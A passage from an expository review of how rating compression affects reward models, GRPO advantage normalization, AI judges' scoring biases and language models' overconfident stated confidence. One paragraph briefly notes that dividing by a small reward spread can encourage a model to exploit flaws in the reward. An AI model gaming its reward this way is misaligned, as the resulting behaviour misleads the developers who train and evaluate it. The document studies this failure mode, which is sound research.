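Razin and colleagues studied what happens when a reward model ranks responses correctly but gives them similar scores. They measure the spread of scores with *reward variance*, the variance of the rewards among a language model's own responses to one prompt. Compressing the rewards linearly with a slope of 0.5 cuts this variance to a quarter of its original value.

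They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over prompts. Training works by estimating which changes to the model would increase the reward, and when all likely responses score about the same, almost no change affects it. Halving the slope divides V by four, which raises the lower bound by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. The actual delay could be longer, since the theorem only gives a minimum.

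They also tested the effect on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. A reward model stood in for the human raters, so its scores were correct by definition. The researchers made a perfectly accurate but compressed version of it by multiplying its scores by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. They also trained five ordinary reward models, which picked the better of two responses from the language model only 59% to 66% of the time. Then they rescaled all the reward models' scores to the same overall spread.

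The compressed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones. Across all seven reward models, including the original, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own responses. But accuracy became more important with longer training, because the inaccurate reward models stopped raising the true reward sooner and could even lower it.

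A slope of 0.001 is far more extreme than anything in the studies of human raters. But applying it to only half of the prompts was useful, because this resembles the case of the legal and coding questions, where different raters handle different topics, and rescaling all the scores together couldn't undo the compression. Razin and colleagues report similar trends with other scaling factors and other shares of prompts.

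### Dividing by the spread

Many developers now use a training method that rescales the rewards separately for each prompt. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the language model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response gets an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. A response's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of all sampled responses to the same prompt, divided by their standard deviation. If the rewards are c + s × q, where q is a response's true quality and s is the slope, subtracting the mean removes c and dividing by the standard deviation removes s. For example, responses worth 2, 3, 4 and 5 have advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Compressing the scale around 3 with a slope of 0.5 turns the rewards into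 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4, but the advantages stay the same. Normalizing also removes the compression when the slope differs between topics, which a single KL penalty coefficient β can't do.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two responses per group, normalization keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. The advantages are always 1 and −1, so a gap of 0.01 due to chance has as much influence as a real gap of 3.

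Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, explain the general problem by splitting each reward into true quality and noise. If the true values in a group have a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.25, noise makes up 20% of the total variance. If raters compress quality by half and the noise stays the same, both variances are 0.25 and noise makes up 50%. Normalization stretches the group back to its full spread, noise included. (If compression shrinks the noise along with the quality, its share stays at 20% and normalization does no harm.)

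Dividing a whole group's rewards by one number changes how much the group counts relative to others, but not the proportion of noise within it. Suppose the true rewards have a standard deviation of 1 for one prompt and 0.1 for another, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 for both. Without division, the second prompt's rewards hardly matter, and noise makes up about 7% of the combined variance. With division, the two prompts count equally, and noise makes up about 42%, because 80% of the second prompt's variance is noise.

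*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, after GRPO's division, the minimum error in each update is inversely proportional to reward variance. Halving the slope therefore quadruples the minimum error if the noise stays the same.

Li and colleagues trained a language model with 8 billion parameters with and without the division. They used 10,000 prompts, eight responses to each, and a reward model that gives fine-grained scores. Removing the division raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares responses, from 48.7% to 52.6%. On creative writing prompts from another test, the win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%. Removing the division made little difference on mathematics problems, where the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

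This pattern fits the researchers' explanation, but they did not vary the noise or the compression directly. The chat and mathematics experiments also used different language models and tasks.

Normalization can also let a minor part of the reward dominate training. If eight good responses all get the top rating and differ only in a tiny bonus for brevity, the subtraction cancels the ratings, the division magnifies the differences in the bonus, and the language model learns only to be brief. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses the opposite case, in which every attempt in a group fails. Because the main reward is then the same for every attempt, a small additional reward can dominate the update, regardless of its weight.

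*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) warns that dividing by a small spread in rewards can exaggerate advantages and encourage a model to exploit flaws in the reward. It suggests leaving out prompts whose rewards barely vary, using reward models that separate outputs better, or adjusting the division. Leaving prompts out saves effort when the responses really are alike, but if compression is hiding their differences, the model loses prompts on which it could still learn to turn good responses into excellent ones.

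Developers therefore have to choose whether to divide by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) argues that these three popular training methods differ mainly in how they treat that standard deviation. Dividing by it protects against slopes that differ between prompts but amplifies noise in prompts where the rewards are close together, and better ratings would reduce both problems.

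### From raters to a trained model

The effects of a given slope on β, pooled rankings and attribute weights can be derived algebraically. Experiments have measured parts of the later stages. For example, Razin and colleagues slowed learning by applying artificial compression. None of these studies measured central tendency in human raters and then followed it through a reward model into a trained language model.

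In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that stressful working conditions could shift raters' preferences in a shared direction, that averaging would not remove the shift, and that training could then amplify it. They also propose tests of this hypothesis. Averaging and training could affect central tendency in the same way, but a shared slope is less harmful than a shared preference for the wrong kind of answer, because it doesn't change the order of the answers.

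A direct test could have two groups of raters score the same responses, with one group given training or examples that lead it to use more of the scale. Researchers would train a reward model on each group's ratings, train a language model with each reward model, and ask new people to compare the language models' responses. They would need to tune β separately for each group. Otherwise, the group with the steeper slope could seem to have given better feedback when its ratings had only weakened the drift penalty.

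## Do AI judges compress their scores too?

Developers often replace human raters with AI judges, but this would not solve the problem if the judges compressed their scores in the same way. The most direct evidence that they do comes from medicine. In the Clock Drawing Test, a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (an accurate clock). Low scores can indicate cognitive impairment.

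Zhang and colleagues took 597 drawings from a large American study of people aged 65 and over, with 100 drawings for each score except 0, for which they had only 97. They showed each drawing to four general-purpose models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet) with a short description of each score. For comparison, they trained several image-recognition models on other drawings from the same study.

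The best of the trained models, ViT-Ordinal, was off by 0.52 points on average, and GPT-5 by 0.67. Both came within one point of the human score about equally often (91% and 92%). But GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings worth 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 drawings worth 5. It moved 34.0% of all drawings toward the middle of the scale, compared with 25.6% for ViT-Ordinal, and its compression slope was 0.049 lower (95% interval 0.002 to 0.096). GPT-5 made the same kind of errors on a separate set of drawings from Thailand. The researchers conclude that the general-purpose models have a central tendency effect.

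### Is it a pull toward the middle?

The difference in slope is small, at 0.049 per point, or about a quarter of a point over the whole scale. Noise in the human scores flattens both models' slopes, so it can't easily explain the difference. But ViT-Ordinal had learned the scorers' habits in borderline cases from drawings scored in the same study, while GPT-5 had only a phrase or two describing each score.

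The difference in inward errors is also weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-5 made more errors overall. The published error figures imply that GPT-5 missed the exact score on about 57% of drawings and ViT-Ordinal on about 42%, so roughly six in ten of each model's errors were inward. Of GPT-5's 203 inward errors, 141 were on drawings whose correct score was 0 or 5, where any error has to be inward.

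At the top of the scale, GPT-5 hardly seems to have told the drawings apart. The study's figures imply the following scores, with the two approximate numbers worked out from the share of good drawings that GPT-5 scored 4 or higher:

| | Scored 5 | Scored 4 | Scored 3 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 drawings worth 5 | 22 | 60 | 18 |
| 100 drawings worth 4 | 26 | about 54 | about 20 |

GPT-5 gave 26 top scores to drawings worth 4, which suggests that it did not see how they differed from better drawings. Zhang and colleagues argue that these scores show GPT-5 can give a 5, so a perceptual limitation does not explain its failure to do so for the better drawings. But a judge that saw the difference and was merely reluctant to give a 5 would save its few 5s for the best drawings. The human scorers may have relied on a distinction that the prompt's descriptions, "reasonably accurate" and "accurate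 depiction", did not convey.

The bottom of the scale looks different. GPT-5 gave a 0 to 34 of the drawings that human scorers rated 0 but to only 2 of those they rated 1, so it did distinguish between the two groups. It seems to have been stricter than the human scorers about what counts as unrecognizable. This could reflect a reluctance to use the lowest score or a literal reading of its description.

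The other three general-purpose models were also harsh. They gave a 3 or lower to between 55% and 72% of the drawings worth 4 or 5, compared with 19% for GPT-5. They rarely gave a 4 or 5 to a drawing worth 3 or less. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 5 to only 3 of the 100 best drawings. Harshness lowers the scores of the best drawings even without any pull toward the middle, but it can't explain why these models also gave a 1 to many drawings worth 0.

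### Examples and rewording

To test whether GPT-5 simply lacked examples, Zhang and colleagues added 30 scored drawings to the prompt, five for each score. The average error fell from 0.67 to 0.56, and the share of top drawings that received a 5 rose from 22% to 52%. The share of bottom drawings that received a 0 rose only from 35% to 41%. The improvement at the top suggests that the original prompt had not made clear where the human scorers drew the line between a 4 and a 5.

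The researchers also tested whether medical language made the model cautious. They replaced the "neuropsychology expert" in the prompt with an "image quality assessment expert". The average error rose to 0.82 and the share of top drawings that received a 5 fell to 5%, while accuracy on drawings worth 0 barely changed. This is evidence against medical caution as the cause. But the new prompt also mentioned that the clock should show 11:10, which the original did not, so GPT-5 may have become stricter about the position of the hands.

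Zhang and colleagues suggest that models learn to avoid extreme scores from human feedback, because human raters avoid them too. This is only a hypothesis, since they did not compare models before and after training on human feedback. It also needs an extra step to explain how the habit carries over, because the language model doesn't normally practise giving scores during this training, so compressed ratings wouldn't directly teach it to rate cautiously.

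### Judges with favourite scores

If human feedback taught models to avoid extreme scores, AI judges should avoid them in other tasks too. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had five models score written answers from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the answers. GPT-4o tended to give a 4, and Mistral Small gave a 4 more often than human raters did. The tendencies described in the study are mostly toward scores near the top of the scale, although Zhang and colleagues cite it as evidence of compression toward the centre.

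These preferences were fairly stable even when individual scores changed. On one dataset, listing the score descriptions from 5 down to 1 changed about a quarter of the scores from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but the overall mix of scores stayed much the same.

A sample answer in the prompt had a larger effect. When Li and colleagues included one with a score between 1 and 4, three of the five judges tended to give scores close to the sample's, wherever it lay on the scale.

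### Averaging over the judge's probabilities

Some bunching appears only because developers keep the judge's most probable score and discard the rest. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each option. Suppose a judge gives one response a 55% chance of a 4 and a 45% chance of a 5, and another a 55% chance of a 4 and a 45% chance of a 3. Both responses receive a 4, but their average scores are 4.45 and 3.55. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues more generally that keeping only the most probable score maps different sets of probabilities to the same number.

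*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared two ways of getting a score from an AI judge: taking its most likely score, or averaging all the possible scores weighted by their probability. The tests used pairs of responses with a known winner. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons across models, prompts and types of question. When GPT-4o scored each response separately from 1 to 9, without explaining its reasoning first, its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 84.0% with the most likely score to 88.0% with the average. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 79.3%.

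Much of the benefit comes from breaking ties, because the judge's probabilities contain distinctions that its written scores lack. GPT-4o's top scores were equal for 17% of the pairs, and the average picked the right winner in 72% of those. Using a 99-point scale instead of a 9-point one did not reduce ties. GPT-4o's top scores were still equal for 20% of pairs, which suggests that it kept using the same few numbers.

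Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first removed some of these distinctions. GPT-4o's probabilities became more concentrated, and their average standard deviation fell from about 10% of the scale's length to 4%. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy when using its average score fell from 79.3% to 72.7%.

Averaging can lower the compression slope rather than raise it. If a judge gives a response a 70% chance of a 5 and a 30% chance of a 4, its most likely score is 5 but its average is 4.7. The average reaches the end of the scale only when the judge is certain, as with a human respondent who reports the mean of several plausible categories. Wang and colleagues measured how well the scores picked winners, which is discrimination rather than compression. In the clock study, averaging could show whether GPT-5 leaned further toward a 5 for the best drawings than for those worth a 4, a difference its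 written scores did not show.

### Small errors are not compressed ratings

Vera Pichardo (2026) reports a different kind of compression in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 345 answers to survey questions, each meant to express a rating from 1 to 5. Claude and GPT-4o then rated the answers. A third method compared the text of each answer with five sample statements, one for each rating. The variance of the errors was 0.21 for Claude, 0.23 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the text comparison. Vera Pichardo calls this fourfold difference "variance compression" and argues that language models' ratings are artificially precise.

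But a small error variance is usually good, and a perfect rater has an error variance of 0. Claude matched the intended rating 73% of the time, while the text comparison matched it only 50% of the time, so Claude's smaller errors largely reflect greater accuracy.

Error variance doesn't determine the compression slope either. If the five ratings are equally common, their variance is 2. A rater with a slope of 0.68 and no noise then has an error variance of 0.32² × 2 = 0.20, almost the same as Claude's. A rater with a slope of 1 and a little noise could have the same error variance.

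Claude's average errors were close to zero for the most extreme ratings. For answers meant to express a 2, its ratings were 0.66 too low on average, which moved them away from the middle. The text comparison, by contrast, pulled high and low ratings toward the middle.

These figures depend on uncertain reference ratings. Vera Pichardo was the only person who set them, and considered about 14 of the 69 original cases open to dispute. Claude may also have written answers that didn't express the intended rating. If an answer meant to express a 2 sounded like a 1, a rating of 1 would be correct but would count as an error.

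### Judging lengths and distances

Language models can also show the pull toward the mean found in experiments on human perception. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) gave nine models four estimation tasks: the ratio of two lines, the position of a marker on a line, the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, and the duration of a conversation from its transcript. The items came in three sessions with overlapping ranges, and the models could see earlier items and their own answers to them. When Llama 4 Maverick estimated line ratios, it overestimated small ratios and underestimated large ones.

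Ma and colleagues then made five changes that should lead a Bayesian judge to rely more on prior knowledge, such as blurring the images, showing more of the earlier items or telling the model their range. They tested each model with these changes on the three tasks that used images. A model gained a point when its weight on the prior rose or stayed the same, and lost a point when the weight fell. It scored 0 if it almost ignored the current item. Of the 27 total scores, 23 were positive.

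This is some evidence that models rely on context when they are unsure, but the scoring was generous. It counted no change at all as a success, and one of the five changes was an explicit instruction to behave like a Bayesian observer. More convincingly, the models' errors generally increased when the researchers gave them a misleading range for earlier items, which fits a pull toward the information in the prompt.

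The pull is not inevitable. GPT-5 Mini was almost perfect when it received the winding path as a text description, and shrinking estimates has no benefit when a judge can determine the exact answer. The clock judges scored each drawing on its own, without example drawings in the prompt, so any pull had to come from their training or the prompt's description of the scale.

### When small amounts get large ratings

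An even stronger distortion appears when language models rate feelings, but it has a different shape. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked nine chat models how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Each amount appeared in a separate prompt. The researchers fitted curves of the form

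strength of feeling = b × amount^ρ

where b sets the overall strength. If the exponent ρ is 1, doubling the amount doubles the rating. The models' exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. Although £12 is 60 times as much as £0.20, a model with an exponent of 0.37 would rate it only about 4.5 times as highly, and one with an exponent of 0.01 would give the two amounts almost the same rating.

Psychologists call this *diminishing sensitivity*, meaning that each extra pound makes less difference than the one before. The table compares it with a pull toward the middle. The baseline is a proportional rating that reaches 50 at £12.

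| Outcome | −£12 | −£3 | −£0.20 | +£0.20 | +£3 | +£12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional rating | −50 | −12.5 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 12.5 | 50 |
| Pull toward the middle, slope 0.5 | −25 | −6.3 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 6.3 | 25 |
| Diminishing sensitivity, exponent 0.2 | −50 | −37.9 | −22.0 | 22.0 | 37.9 | 50 |

Central tendency brings every rating closer to 0, whereas diminishing sensitivity moves the ratings of small gains and losses away from 0, toward the ends of the scale. For example, Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £2 or less at 76% of the maximum on average. A researcher who tested only gains could still mistake diminishing sensitivity for central tendency, because the ratings of gains in the last row rise from 22 to 50 instead of from 0.8 to 50, a slope of 0.57 relative to the baseline. Diminishing sensitivity is also not clearly an error, since winning £12 need not feel 60 times as good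 as winning 20p.

The distortion depended heavily on what else the models could see. Two of them also rated the amounts with their own earlier ratings in view, which raised the exponents to between 0.34 and 0.56. When they rated all the amounts in one list, the exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, making the ratings almost proportional to the amounts. The list also changed the answer format, but the increase from seeing earlier ratings suggests that comparison itself helped.

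Marks and Vollberg also have earlier data from a version of Llama 3.1 405B that had not been trained on human feedback. Its exponent was about 0.07, so feedback is unlikely to be the only cause of the flattening. This doesn't rule out Zhang and colleagues' hypothesis, because the errors in the clock study have a different shape, but it shows why researchers should also test models from before this stage of training.

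### How general is the effect?

The clock study found errors at both ends of the scale in models from three developers, but it covered only one kind of drawing and one scoring system. On other tasks, models often give too many high scores rather than too few. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two models gave near-perfect marks to most mathematics answers, and their marks were almost uncorrelated with human ones. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) found that two of three older models greatly overrated attempts at difficult mathematical proofs, in one case giving 22 times the human score.

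AI judges can also differ widely in overall severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI judges score 977 Portuguese-language student essays from 0 to 1000. The harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points, and switching to another version of a model shifted scores by up to 133 points. Correcting for severity would leave any compression in place.

Common checks on AI judges can miss compression. In Sunkavalli's study, each judge's scores had a correlation with human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, but halving the spread of a judge's scores wouldn't change its correlation. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) checks that human and AI raters used all five categories of its scale. This check would expose a judge that never gave the lowest or highest score, but GPT-5 used both ends of the clock scale and still got most of the extreme drawings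 wrong.

Results also depend on the choice of scale. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, found that no single range of scores worked best across judges and datasets, although scores based on the judge's full probability distribution usually performed better than the single most probable score. A compression slope measured for one judge on one task is therefore a poor guide to other judges or tasks. The evidence for a pull toward the mean is strongest when models estimate quantities and can see earlier items. When they grade written work, the clustering of scores near the top of the scale and differences in severity are at least as important.

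## Does verbalized model confidence gather in the middle of the scale?

When language models answer questions and state their confidence, most of the ratings are near the top of the scale, not in the middle. Their forecasts of events may lean toward 50%, but there is little evidence for this, and the two main tests disagree.

### Favourite numbers near the top

Dai and Wang gave their six models about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. After each answer, the model stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty"). The table shows averages across the three sets of questions.

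| Model | Most common report | How often | Correct when giving it | Share of the three most common reports | Different values used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 85.3% | 21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 78.2% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 81.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 88.6% | 19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 90.3% | 15 |
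| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 92.1% | 17 |

Dai and Wang call this repeated use of the same few values confidence discretization, but the bigger problem is that those values are too high. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported complete certainty for about two thirds of its answers, and a fifth of those were wrong.

A pull toward the midpoint can't explain these results, because it would produce many reports near 50. A pull toward the mean is harder to rule out. The models answered 68% to 81% of the questions correctly, so reports pulled toward a model's actual average accuracy would gather around 70 or 80. The most common reports are well above that, and they stay the same when the questions get harder. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 85% on general knowledge to 74% on misconceptions, but its most common report was 95 on both. A pull toward a fixed overestimate of the model's accuracy could still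 produce this pattern.

OpenAI and Google have released newer models since this study, and the figures may not hold for them.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence reports can be poorly calibrated, meaning they are too high or too low compared with the share of answers that are correct. They can also have poor discrimination, meaning they are no higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

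The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

A common measure of discrimination is the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination.

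A model that gives a confidence of 95 for every answer and gets 85% of them right has an ECE of |0.85 − 0.95| = 0.10, because all its answers fall into one bin. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every comparison between a correct and a wrong answer is a tie. The table compares this model with three others that also get 85 out of 100 answers right. The last column is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

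| Reports | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 for every answer | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.138 |
| 85 for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.128 |
| 95 for 80 answers (76 correct), 45 for the other 20 (9 correct) | 0 | 0.81 | 0.088 |
| 100 for the same 80 answers, 99 for the same 20 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.148 |

The second model is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. The fourth model's reports all fall within one point of each other at the top of the scale, but it discriminates as well as the third because AUROC depends only on the order of the reports. Dai and Wang's models were somewhat like the fourth. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.74 to 0.88, so lower confidence was a useful warning that an answer might be wrong, even though the reported numbers were poor probabilities.

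Discretization also makes the ECE unstable, because most bins are nearly empty. For the same set of GPT-5.2 confidence reports on the general knowledge questions, the ECE was 0.082 with ten bins of equal width and 0.051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers.

Dai and Wang's main measure is *meta-d′*, which comes from signal detection theory. In the kind of experiment that Woodford describes, a person hears one of two sounds and says which it was. Saying "A" when the sound was A is a hit, and saying "A" when it was B is a false alarm. The person's ability to tell the sounds apart is

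d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. With 84% hits and 16% false alarms, d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2. Meta-d′ asks how well the person's confidence separates their own right and wrong responses. It is the d′ that would account for the confidence ratings if they used all the information behind the responses. A ratio of meta-d′ to d′ below 1 then means that some of this information didn't reach the ratings.

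Dai and Wang, by contrast, calculate d′ from confidence too. They count high confidence in a correct answer as a hit and high confidence in a wrong answer as a false alarm. Their meta-d′ uses the same definitions, with a cut at 90% or 95% of the scale. These definitions give 1.25 + 0.62 = 1.87 for the third model in the table, which is highly confident in 76 of its 85 correct answers and 4 of its 15 wrong ones.

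Both parts of their ratio therefore come from one set of reports, divided at different points. If confidence in correct answers and in wrong answers followed two normal curves with the same spread, every cut would give the same d′. The ratio would then be 1, however little information the model had about its own accuracy. GPT-5.2's ratio of 0.92 therefore does not mean that its reports contain 92% of the information it has about its answers. Their meta-d′ is still a reasonable measure of discrimination at one cut.

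### Changing the scale

Dai and Wang then varied the number of steps on the scale. They added a seventh model, Llama 3 8B, to this comparison, and all seven had their highest meta-d′ on a 0–20 scale:

| Scale | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average meta-d′ | 1.34 | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.49 | 1.51 |
| Average ratio to d′ | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

The models also varied their reports more on the 0–20 scale, although it has fewer values to choose from. On general knowledge, GPT-5.2's reports were about as varied as if it had used three values equally often on the 0–100 scale and seven on the 0–20 scale. The advantage of the 0–20 scale was the same size when Dai and Wang tested higher temperatures on two models and when they tested two other prompts on one.

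The advantage may partly come from the fixed cutoffs. A report above 90% of the scale must be 5 on the 0–5 scale or 10 on the 0–10 scale, but it can be 19 or 20 on the 0–20 scale and anything from 91 to 100 on the 0–100 scale. So "high confidence" means something different on each scale. AUROC needs no cutoff and would allow a fairer comparison.

The improvement in calibration depends heavily on how the confidence scores are binned. With bins of equal width, moving from a 0–100 scale to a 0–20 scale reduced GPT-5.2's ECE on general knowledge from 0.082 to 0.054. With bins holding equal numbers of responses, it fell only from 0.051 to 0.048. A 0–20 scale is easy to try, but these results don't establish that it gives much better probabilities.

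Dai and Wang also raised the bottom of the scale. Raising it from 0 to 20 made little difference, but raising it to 60 lowered the meta-d′ ratio for every model, from 0.92 to 0.69 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.62 to 0.43 for Qwen3-30B. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's reports covered about 12 points on the 0–100 scale but only about 3 on the 60–100 scale, compared with the roughly 5 expected if the model had adjusted in proportion.

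Here, too, the fixed cut could account for some of the drop. To compare scales, the researchers converted each report to its position between the bottom and the top. A report of 95 is at 0.95 on the 0–100 scale but at (95 − 60) / 40 = 0.875 on the 60–100 scale, which is below both cuts. A model that kept reporting 95 despite the new lower limit would therefore go from "high" to "low" confidence.

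The last set of scales had unusual limits, such as 3–38. Only 7 of the 36 whole numbers in that range are multiples of five, but the models chose multiples of five in 58% to 68% of their reports. Between 9% and 21% of the reports were outside the range by more than 5% of its width. On a 0–97 scale, which is the usual scale without its top three numbers, the ratio fell slightly for every model. These models seem to follow the limits only loosely and keep using familiar numbers where they can.

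### Small models that are almost always certain

The pile-up near the top of the scale is even more severe in smaller models. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gave 524 trivia questions to seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. On average, the models reported a confidence of 95 or higher for 91.7% of their answers. Two of the models never reported a confidence below 50. AUROCs ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, and the few answers with lower confidence accounted for most of the separation between correct and incorrect answers.

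Cacioli tested only one short request for a number, so a fuller prompt might do better. Replacing the number with ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", disrupted the models' answers to the questions themselves, so it was not a useful test. Five models that had answered 59% to 76% of the questions correctly then got fewer than 5% right.

A model's confidence can also contradict its other choices. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, collected 15,000 confidence reports from five small Qwen2.5 models, and 13,121 of them were 90 or higher. The researchers also gave the models the option to pass, with 1 point for a correct answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for passing. If the chance of being correct is p, the expected score for answering is

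p − 2 × (1 − p) = 3p − 2

Answering is therefore worthwhile whenever p is above 2/3, and a model that is 90% sure should never pass. But the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had reported confidence of at least 90. They also described their confidence using one of five labels, ranging from "certain" to "no idea", and the rank correlation between the numbers and the labels was only 0.13. The numbers therefore don't measure a stable degree of belief that the models also use to decide whether to answer.

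The same study shows that good calibration can hide poor discrimination. Ghosh and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and used the agreement among them as a second measure of confidence. They converted both this measure and the verbal labels into calibrated probabilities, then compared them on 842 questions. The verbal labels had a better ECE (0.037 against 0.070) but a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147).

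The Brier score can be split into three parts, which explains the apparent contradiction:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy, so it is the same for both measures. Resolution is the average squared difference between the accuracy at each confidence level and the overall accuracy. It was 0.032 for the verbal labels and 0.064 for agreement among samples. Only 28% of the answers were correct, and the calibrated verbal confidence mostly stayed near that figure, much like the model whose confidence is always 85. A low ECE after calibration is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence distinguishes its correct answers from its mistakes.

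### Why are the numbers so high?

One possible cause is that models tend to write certain numbers. Dai and Wang examined the probabilities two models gave to the next piece of text just before each stated its confidence. On the 0–100 scale, multiples of five made up 92% and 94% of the total probability of the five most likely options. On the 0–20 scale, this fell to 67% and 70%. They see this as evidence that the models are more likely to write numbers that were common in their training text.

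But a model generates its written number from these same probabilities, so the two were bound to favour the same values. Testing the explanation would require counts of the numbers in the training text. A preference for round numbers also doesn't explain why models give 95 more often than 50 or 20. People may write "100% sure" much more often than "20% sure", but this is a guess about the training text.

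Training could also raise confidence. If human raters prefer answers that sound certain, a reward model will learn to favour them. Even a reward for correct answers alone gives a model no reason to report doubt, because the stated confidence doesn't affect the reward. A penalty equal to the Brier score does. If the true chance of being correct is q and the model reports p, the expected penalty is

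q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p²

The derivative with respect to p is 2 × (p − q), so the penalty is lowest when p = q. Statisticians call a scoring method with this property a *proper scoring rule*. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes training GPT-OSS-120b on forecasting questions with five such rules. The version trained on the Brier score had the best AUROC, while the version trained on a logarithmic score had the lowest ECE. So the choice of reward affects calibration and discrimination even among proper scoring rules.

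This shows that training can change confidence, but not that ordinary training on human feedback caused the pile-up. A direct test would compare a model before and after that training. Ghosh and colleagues planned such a comparison, but their model from before the training used almost only the labels "certain" and "no idea", so they left it out.

The third possibility is that the models lack internal information about when they are wrong. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this with Gemma 3 4B, which answered 57% of 1,000 trivia questions correctly. The model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.554. The AUROC was 0.701 for the spread of its probabilities for the first token of its answer, and 0.805 for a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity.

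The probe's score calls for some caution because the probe learned from other questions with labels showing which answers were correct, and the model had no such help when stating its confidence. The probe might also have learned which kinds of question are hard. In a related task, Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. On factual questions, a classifier that saw only the question's words usually matched the probes on the model's early layers, although probes on later layers did better. The spread of the answer probabilities needs no labels, however, and it still beat the stated confidence, so at least some useful information was available to the model but missing from the confidence it stated.

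Cacioli then tried to train the model to report that information. The model answered each of 2,000 training questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set the target confidence for that question, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The original plan excluded questions on which the most common answer was wrong. That left almost no examples with low target confidence, and the AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. When Cacioli included those questions, the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on shuffled targets scored 0.501.

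The second attempt was not part of the original plan and needs replication. It also lowered accuracy on the test questions from 57% to 50%, and the model may have learned which topics it tends to get wrong instead of how to consult its own uncertainty. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the original pile-up came from a complete lack of self-knowledge.

The trained model did not use the middle of the scale either. Its reported confidence was 5% for about half of the questions and 95% for the other half, and its accuracy in these groups was 22% and 77%. This split in confidence probably reflects its training targets, since the model had got 85% of the training questions either right every time or wrong every time.

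### People's probabilities lean toward 50%

In question answering, a model rates the answer it has just picked, so a confident model gives a high number. In forecasting, someone else has chosen the event, so a confident model might give a number at either end of the scale. A forecast of 50% means that the event seems as likely to happen as not.

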